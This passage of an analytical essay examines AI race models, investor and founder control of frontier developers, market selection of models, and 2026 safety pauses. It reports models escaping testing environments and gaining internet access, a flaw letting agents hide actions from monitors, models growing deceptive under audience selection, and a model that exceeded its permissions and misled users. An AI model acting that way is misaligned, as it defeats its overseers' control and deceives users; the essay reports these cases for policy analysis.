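| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability, and set the value of a head start so that they would choose this split. The other rows follow from these inputs. If racing instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces that chance to about 4 per cent.

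The relative importance of the reward for speed is also uncertain. In the table, removing it closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the developers already take into account all of the danger they create, removing it closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. With the lower chance of catastrophe, these figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

A common rule that leaves 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research is close to a pause. It reduces the danger so much because Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime, and that half of this growth needs no dedicated computing power. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and neither the racing developers nor the common rule would slow the takeoff. The 69-month figure therefore depends on the assumption that extra time makes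 AI safer.

Requiring more safety spending would lower the risk of catastrophe but leave it high. If every developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research, they would raise the share for capability to 75 per cent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls but not speed.

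One developer's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds everyone. This result is less encouraging than the advice that a developer should bind itself to restraint, but rivals slow down in both models.

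In Gan's model, publishing everything would be as effective as a common rule. If every developer shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead by going faster, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. But real companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

### How the models differ

All five models assume that firms or teams choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. They therefore show what would happen if firms maximised profit, but not that real firms do so.

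| Model | Competitors | What each one chooses | What it loses in a catastrophe | Can it respond to its rivals' moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Safety | Everything it could have gained | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | Resources for speed or safety | More than it could gain, if there are many firms | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Two | When to release | Damages for its own model | Once |
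| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | Speed at every moment | All future profit | Constantly |
| Gan | Usually three | A constant share for capability research | The company and the prize | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether firms decide once or repeatedly, as the last column shows. Firms that decide only once cannot respond to what a rival has done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can slow down as long as the other does and start racing if the other doesn't. This gives both firms a reason to hold back that is missing from models with a single decision.

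Fudenberg and Koh model only two developers. With ten, each would have to watch nine others, and a developer that expected to fail anyway might have little to lose by racing. The model also leaves out newcomers, who could enter while the two established firms were holding back.

### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

The two models that examine this question seem to contradict each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In their model, two teams with *e* equal to 1 and *μ* equal to 2 both choose complete safety if nobody knows any team's capability. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

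A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team worries about being overtaken. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to set its safety level below the stronger team's by the size of the capability gap. If the gap is 0.3 and *e* is 1, the stronger team can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 before the weaker one finds it worthwhile to try to overtake. A leader that knows its rival is close behind is therefore less careful.

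There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, though complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough to win without taking risks.

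Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. In this version of their model, a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, some time after developing it. A firm could therefore abandon joint pacing and build up a lead before its rival noticed. In the earlier example, pacing was possible only above a danger of 2 per cent a year. If a profit next year is worth about 8 per cent less than one today, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a danger of 2.5 per cent a year sustains pacing only when progress stays hidden for no more than about two years. At 4 per cent, the limit is about ten years. Above 6 per cent, pacing can hold however long the delay is.

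The two results are compatible because competitors in the two models learn different things and can respond to them differently. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice. They can use this information to decide how much risk to take, but not to reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals have done and still have time to react.

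Letting outside evaluators track progress inside AI companies, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, would make it harder for a developer to break away in secret, but it could also show a leader that a rival is only a month behind. Evaluators would probably help more if developers still had years to respond to each other. Near the end of a race, when it would be too late to respond, the warning from Armstrong and colleagues is more relevant.

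### A race in the laboratory

People may not behave like the firms in any of these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs, and in each round each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

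Unsafe choices made it more likely that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. For players who always chose unsafe development, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. Players who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players in the 60 per cent group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 90 per cent group.

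The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did. In the most detailed analysis, when the players were level and the person replying had just played safely, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers chose these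 analyses after their original hypotheses had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

The experiment also can't show whether competition reduces safety, because every group faced the same competition. Unsafe choices didn't put anyone else at risk, so players had no harm to others to consider. The experiment does suggest that people respond to what their rivals do, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. This can increase safety as well as reduce it, since a safe move by the opponent made people more likely to return to safe development.

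### Are developers forced to neglect safety?

The claim that competition forces firms to neglect safety gets its strongest support from Choi and colleagues' model when a firm gains more from a head start than it loses by releasing early. Each firm then does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so convincing it that the rival will wait doesn't change its decision. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan support the weaker claim that competition tends to reduce safety. They model the race differently, but all find that adding competitors usually increases the danger.

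However, competition does not always force profit-maximising firms to neglect safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about money and still hold back when the danger is high enough. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms wait when a head start is worth little, and sometimes wait longer than would maximise their joint profit. In intermediate cases, firms race only because they expect each other to, and could stop if those expectations changed. Which case applies to real developers depends on how great the danger is, how much a head start is worth, and how far safety research lags behind. Nobody has measured any of these well.

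Even in Gan's model, where racing is much more dangerous than following a common rule, a careful developer can survive. If one of the three companies slows to the common rule's pace while the others keep racing, it finishes about four years after them, and by Gan's formulas its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. But its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because all three companies are more likely to escape a catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the company keeps its value and can pay its bills during those four years, which depends on whether investors keep funding a developer so far behind.

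## Does market selection work on AI developers as it does on ordinary firms?

If market selection works on AI developers at all, investors, suppliers and staff may have as much influence as customers over which companies survive. A bus company that loses passengers also loses the profit it would have spent on new buses, but a frontier developer can grow for years without making a profit, as long as investors pay for its computing power.

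### A market with few firms

In late 2026 about five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several Chinese developers are close behind. Alchian could ignore individual luck because he was describing industries with many firms, where good and bad luck roughly cancel out, but they don't cancel out among five. If the most careful of the five went bankrupt because it built a data centre at the wrong time, its failure would have nothing to do with safety.

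New rivals can't easily enter frontier AI development. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Very few newcomers could raise even one year of these payments, so the threat of new entrants does little to reduce slack among frontier developers.

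The stronger competitive threat comes from developers slightly behind the frontier. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt the models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The estimate is a year old, and the gap varies from task to task. But if the lag is still only a few months, a frontier developer's market power lasts about as long as its lead. A developer that held back every model for an extra three months might end up selling something customers could get elsewhere for the price of running it.

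Selection also works only if firms keep their habits long enough for those habits to affect which firms grow. AI developers change theirs quickly. They have rewritten their safety frameworks every year or two, and researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs. A careless developer and a careful one might therefore swap habits before the careless one has outgrown the other.

AI developers that stop competing often don't close. Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI later in 2024. All three start-ups had been trying to pay for ever larger models without a big enough business to support them. Selection can be fast, since Inflection was only two years old. But these companies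 ran into trouble over money and customers, so their cases provide little evidence about whether a developer can be careful and still survive.

### Growing on other people's money

Unlike the firms in the retained-earnings models, Anthropic has grown much faster than its profits could have paid for. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Yet its operating profit was only $974 million in the second quarter, and it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

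Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. Most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable as Anthropic's value rose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

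At the end of September Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover almost sixty years of losses at the third quarter's rate. It could easily afford an expensive safety measure this year. But its commitments of $895.4 billion equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it has to keep growing quickly or keep raising money. A measure that slowed its growth for several years could leave it unable to pay for computing power it has already promised to buy.

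OpenAI has depended on outside money even more. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $8 billion more cash than it took in. In September 2025, The Information had reported that OpenAI expected a total cash shortfall of $115 billion by the end of 2029. Neither report named its sources, and forecasts in this industry go out of date within months. Still, a company that plans to lose this much money has to keep persuading investors that the profits will come.

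### The case that backers do the selecting

The best evidence that backers can overrule a developer's formal leaders comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled the company. Its members owed investors nothing, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

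Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

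OpenAI's board had every legal power it needed when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. It lost the dispute because the staff and computing power that made the company valuable could have moved to Microsoft within days. This kind of selection can act before a careful company shrinks or goes bankrupt.

OpenAI's 2023 board crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Staff opposed the dismissal partly out of loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board explained. The crisis shows that staff and a large backer together can defeat a board, but not that they would have done so over a safety measure. Staff who cared about safety could also threaten to leave over a reckless chief executive.

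OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is a better test, because investors tied funding to it. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to arrange an investment of up to $40 billion but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In October, OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

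Investors were able to remove the part of OpenAI's charter that limited their returns, but state officials protected the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI had originally planned to end that control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's board.

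Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 added another kind of pressure. In a separate private sale, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares. All six make chips or rent out computing power. Alphabet also competes with Anthropic, and its subsidiary Google already held a stake worth more than $100 billion.

Anthropic buys computing power from a rival, Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. That monthly payment is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. If the rival cut off the supply, it could cripple Anthropic, but it would also lose a very lucrative customer.

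Nobody has reported that any of these suppliers asked Anthropic to be less careful, but they may not need to ask. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic tries to sound like as normal a company as it can and plays down how much it would give up for safety. Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their own successors, and it will not slow down on its own. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school says the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". But lawyers write these filings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the filings are a poor guide to what its leaders will do.

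### The case that founders can say no

The listing also provides some of the best evidence for the other side. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives ordinary shareholders very little say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, whatever happens to their other shares.

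Investors knew all this and bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the first trade was at $111.50. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock. They may have done so, since nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the unusual charter. But investors were evidently willing to fund a company that says it may put something else before their profits.

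A discount would also have done little harm. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, so the company sold about 5.4 per cent of itself to raise $81.3 billion. If doubts about the charter had lowered the price by a tenth, it would have had to sell about 6.0 per cent to raise the same sum. Investors who mildly dislike a safety policy therefore make it a little more expensive, and can stop it only if nearly all of them refuse to invest at the same time.

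The charter also protects the company against takeovers like the one that ended the careful bus company's brake checks. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a real example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). When Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, its directors had to accept if the price was high enough, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will also serve overlapping three-year terms, so replacing a majority of the board will be slow.

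None of this obliges the company to spend more on safety. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so the people an AI system might hurt can't enforce that purpose. The trust may not be much of a check either. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule it if employees agree, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. A critical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concludes that shareholders have to take it on faith that the founders will do the right thing.

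On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's structure allows him to keep this promise. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

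Anthropic's arrangement is less unusual among AI developers than it would be elsewhere:

| Developer | Who controls the board | What pays for the AI work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Customers and outside investors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the co-founders | Customers and outside investors |
| Google | Two co-founders, with just over half the votes in Alphabet | Profits from advertising and other services |
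| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Profits from advertising |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | SpaceX's investors and its other businesses |

Outside shareholders can't take control of any of the five against these people's wishes. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but that matters mainly to a company that needs more money.

Google has the least need for outside funding because it could pay for its AI research out of advertising for years. This makes it hard to defend the claim that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. Alphabet, its parent company, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so a safety measure that cost $5 billion a year would take less than 4 per cent of it. But Alphabet's management, not its researchers, decides how to use that money. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, negotiated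 for years for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned it down.

Zuckerberg has shown how much a founder in control can spend on something investors dislike. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $80 billion between 2020 and 2025. The share price fell by about three quarters from its peak in 2021 to its low in November 2022, and Zuckerberg kept his job and the division. But he responded by laying off 11,000 people that month. Investors couldn't remove him but still influenced him, perhaps because he and his staff owned so many shares.

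### Error, entrenchment, market power and values

A founder's control is a form of entrenchment, one of the four reasons ordinary firms fail to maximise profit. Studies of American anti-takeover laws found that protected managers relaxed mainly where competition was weak. If AI founders behave the same way, their control will not make them much more careful while several rivals are close behind. But those studies measured how much effort managers avoided and how much they spent on wages, and a founder who fears a catastrophe has a stronger motive to sacrifice profit than a manager who wants an easier job.

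AI developers can make huge errors. They find out within weeks whether programmers prefer a new model, and correct themselves quickly. But they have to order data centres years before they know how much computing power customers will want. If Anthropic's commitments turned out to be 1 per cent too large, the mistake would cost it about $9 billion. The direct cost of many precautions, including a great deal of safety testing, would be small by comparison. Developers get even slower feedback on how well they are preventing rare disasters, so they can mistakenly be either more or less careful than is profitable.

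A frontier developer has enough market power to charge far more for an answer than it spends on the electricity and chips to produce it. That doesn't leave much spare profit, because the developer has to recover the cost of training the model before a rival releases a better one. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about 3 per cent of revenue. Its slack comes mainly from money raised from investors, who provided it because they expect large profits later.

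The remaining source is the values of the people in charge. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that the company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit. At the offer price that stock would be worth about $75 billion. But giving away money is different from giving up profit to avoid harm. A founder who plans to spend a fortune on good causes may want it to be as large as possible. As Hart and Zingales argued about shareholders, a donation can't undo a disaster that the company caused.

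Staff also have influence, as OpenAI's board discovered. Anthropic's employees have their own class of shares, with votes on certain questions. They also own stock, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of theirs from the first day of trading. An employee with several million dollars in shares may still resign over safety, but has more to lose by objecting than the drivers who accept slightly lower pay to work for a careful bus company.

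### Does fast growth speed up selection?

Selection depends only on the differences between firms' growth rates, so rapid growth alone doesn't speed it up. If every developer grew tenfold in a year, their market shares would stay the same. But when companies grow this quickly, their growth rates also tend to differ widely.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate while an equally large rival grew by 60 per cent a quarter, Anthropic's share of their combined revenue would fall from half to a tenth in about six and a half years. If the rival doubled every quarter, the fall would take less than two years. In most older industries, a shift on this scale takes decades.

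But no developer keeps such an advantage for long. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did badly in the third quarter partly because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI released an impressive new one, and he expects Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth. When the lead changes with each new model, a developer can win back lost customers within months. A precaution that costs 1 per cent of revenue has little effect compared with these swings, so selection would take a long time to remove it.

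A delay reduces revenue by a larger share at a fast-growing AI developer than at an ordinary firm. Revenue that grows by 47 per cent a quarter grows by nearly 14 per cent a month. If a pause for extra testing pushed all of a developer's future growth back by one month, its revenue would then be about 12 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been at the same date, for as long as that growth continued. For Anthropic, the loss would start at nearly $700 million a month. A bus company that grows by 5 per cent a year would lose only 0.4 per cent of its revenue from a one-month delay.

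The actual cost would be lower than this calculation suggests if a pause affects only one product, or if customers wait for the new model instead of going elsewhere, and higher if a rival uses the month to win customers who never come back. Either way, rapid growth makes a precaution that takes time far more expensive than one that takes only money. A developer with $131.8 billion in the bank can survive the loss but may still lose its position, because a month can be a large part of a developer's lead over its rivals.

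Investors may also become less patient. The rise in AI shares had slowed in the weeks before Anthropic's listing as people worried about spending on data centres and weaker demand. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran, thinks the market is moving on from investing "in compute at any cost". If so, developers will have to justify more of their spending with the revenue it brings in, and investors would have an obvious reason to question safety research that improves no product.

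### Selection among AI models

Markets select AI models as well as the companies that make them. Developers decide which versions to release and build on, and customers decide which to use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will favour selfish systems. By selfishness he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

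Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring survive. AI models differ from one another, new versions resemble the ones they were developed from, and developers copy the successful models and abandon the rest. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, since cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold between people and much more capable machines.

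Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI agents work best, because their rivals do. He predicts that such agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints", in a passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025).

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. A process can meet these minimal conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so models do not descend in separate lines. Engineers also make large changes on purpose, whereas biological evolution mostly works through small changes that nobody planned.

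The most important difference is who does the selecting. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but breeders wanted friendly animals and didn't let aggressive ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are similarly domesticated, because people decide which models to train and release, and they want helpful, obedient ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that if advanced systems ever "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection could make them very dangerous.

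Boudry extends the argument to markets. He writes that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products, because customers choose what sells. His examples are aviation and nuclear power, which became safer even though companies competed. But regulation seems to have done at least as much as customers to make these technologies safer. Travellers soon went back to the DC-10 after its crashes, and Boudry himself attributes the safety of nuclear power partly to public fear and heavy regulation.

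The comparison with dogs also assumes that buyers can see the traits they are selecting. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". An owner soon learns whether a dog bites, but a customer may not notice when a chatbot confidently gives a false answer, and may prefer that chatbot to one that admits it doesn't know. Buyers who want honest models would then be selecting dishonest ones by mistake.

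Batu El and James Zou tested something close to this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Two small language models wrote sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. Other language models simulated the customers, voters and readers, and chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the writing models to produce more text like the chosen versions.

The training improved the models' results but also made them more deceptive. In the results that El and Zou highlight, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

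These are relative increases, so a large one can start from a low level. The audiences were simulated, and real people might have been harder or easier to fool. El and Zou's only measure against deception was telling the models to be truthful, whereas real developers usually train models against deception while training them to please users.

Even so, the experiment weakens Boudry's argument more than it supports Hendrycks's. It shows that selection by an audience can favour deception even when nobody wants to be deceived. But the models deceived people to sell a product or win a vote, which were goals their users had given them. Nothing in the results suggests that they had begun to protect themselves or seek power.

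In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas. The company later explained that it had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. It withdrew the update within days, after complaints. Selection by users had produced a trait that many of them disliked once they recognised it, and the developer then removed it, as a breeder would.

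People can choose the traits of AI models, as breeders do with animals, only while people are the ones developing them. When Boudry published his essay in February 2025, he could point out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. Anthropic now plans for its models to do much of the work of building their successors, and warns investors that a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". People would still decide what to release, but they would know less about how each new model got its traits.

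## What have AI developers done when safety cost them time or money?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. Both have since weakened some of their promises because of what rivals were doing or might do. They have also stopped valuable work for weeks at a time. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to disclose.

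### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level needed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's own wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was a little softer: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

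OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

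There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop all of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards and 90 of the criminals switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards stop only ten attacks, while burdening honest customers just as much. Even a company that cared only about preventing harm might then spend its money on something else.

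But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence other developers' standards. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 4 and still be more protective. A third developer with the same clause could do the same. The condition that overall risk must not rise is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

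The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Faster tests can be just as thorough, so the shorter time doesn't prove that OpenAI had become less careful, though some testers thought it had.

Anthropic loosened its policy in two steps. In May 2025, it narrowed its stricter security standard, which no longer had to protect a model from theft by certain employees. Eight days later, it released the first model to which it applied that standard. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect and dropped the pledge to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The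 new version added regular risk reports, outside reviews of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead can't. A rule like this requires the least restraint when several developers are level, because none of them has a significant lead.

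### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and other developers escaped from their testing environments. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Fortune (2026) points out that the pause was only partial, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

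OpenAI's framework also slowed down a particular model. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical abilities in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

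This is the clearest case of a framework delaying a developer, although the release began less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI didn't follow the framework in every respect. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before it had a model at the Critical level, but it was still working on the rewrite when it announced the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

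OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

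Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

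OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests in which the model didn't stay reliably within its permissions. The model was also more inclined than its predecessors to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI can still train later models from the same base, so it has not wasted everything it spent on this one.

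Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns.

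| Company | What it did in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Put its largest planned training run on hold | Started it on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Slowed work on Astra from 7 August | Began the release on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models on 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
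| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Paused riskier training environments | The pause lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of new frontier models | The delay was for six weeks |
| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | A postponement, not a cancellation |

Most of these measures were temporary from the start, so their ending doesn't mean the companies gave in. BP abandoned its climate target because investors objected to the cost, whereas OpenAI says it resumed training because it had made the repairs. If OpenAI cut the repairs short because a rival was catching up, the two cases would be more alike, and its own account isn't enough to rule this out.

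### What the precautions cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors.

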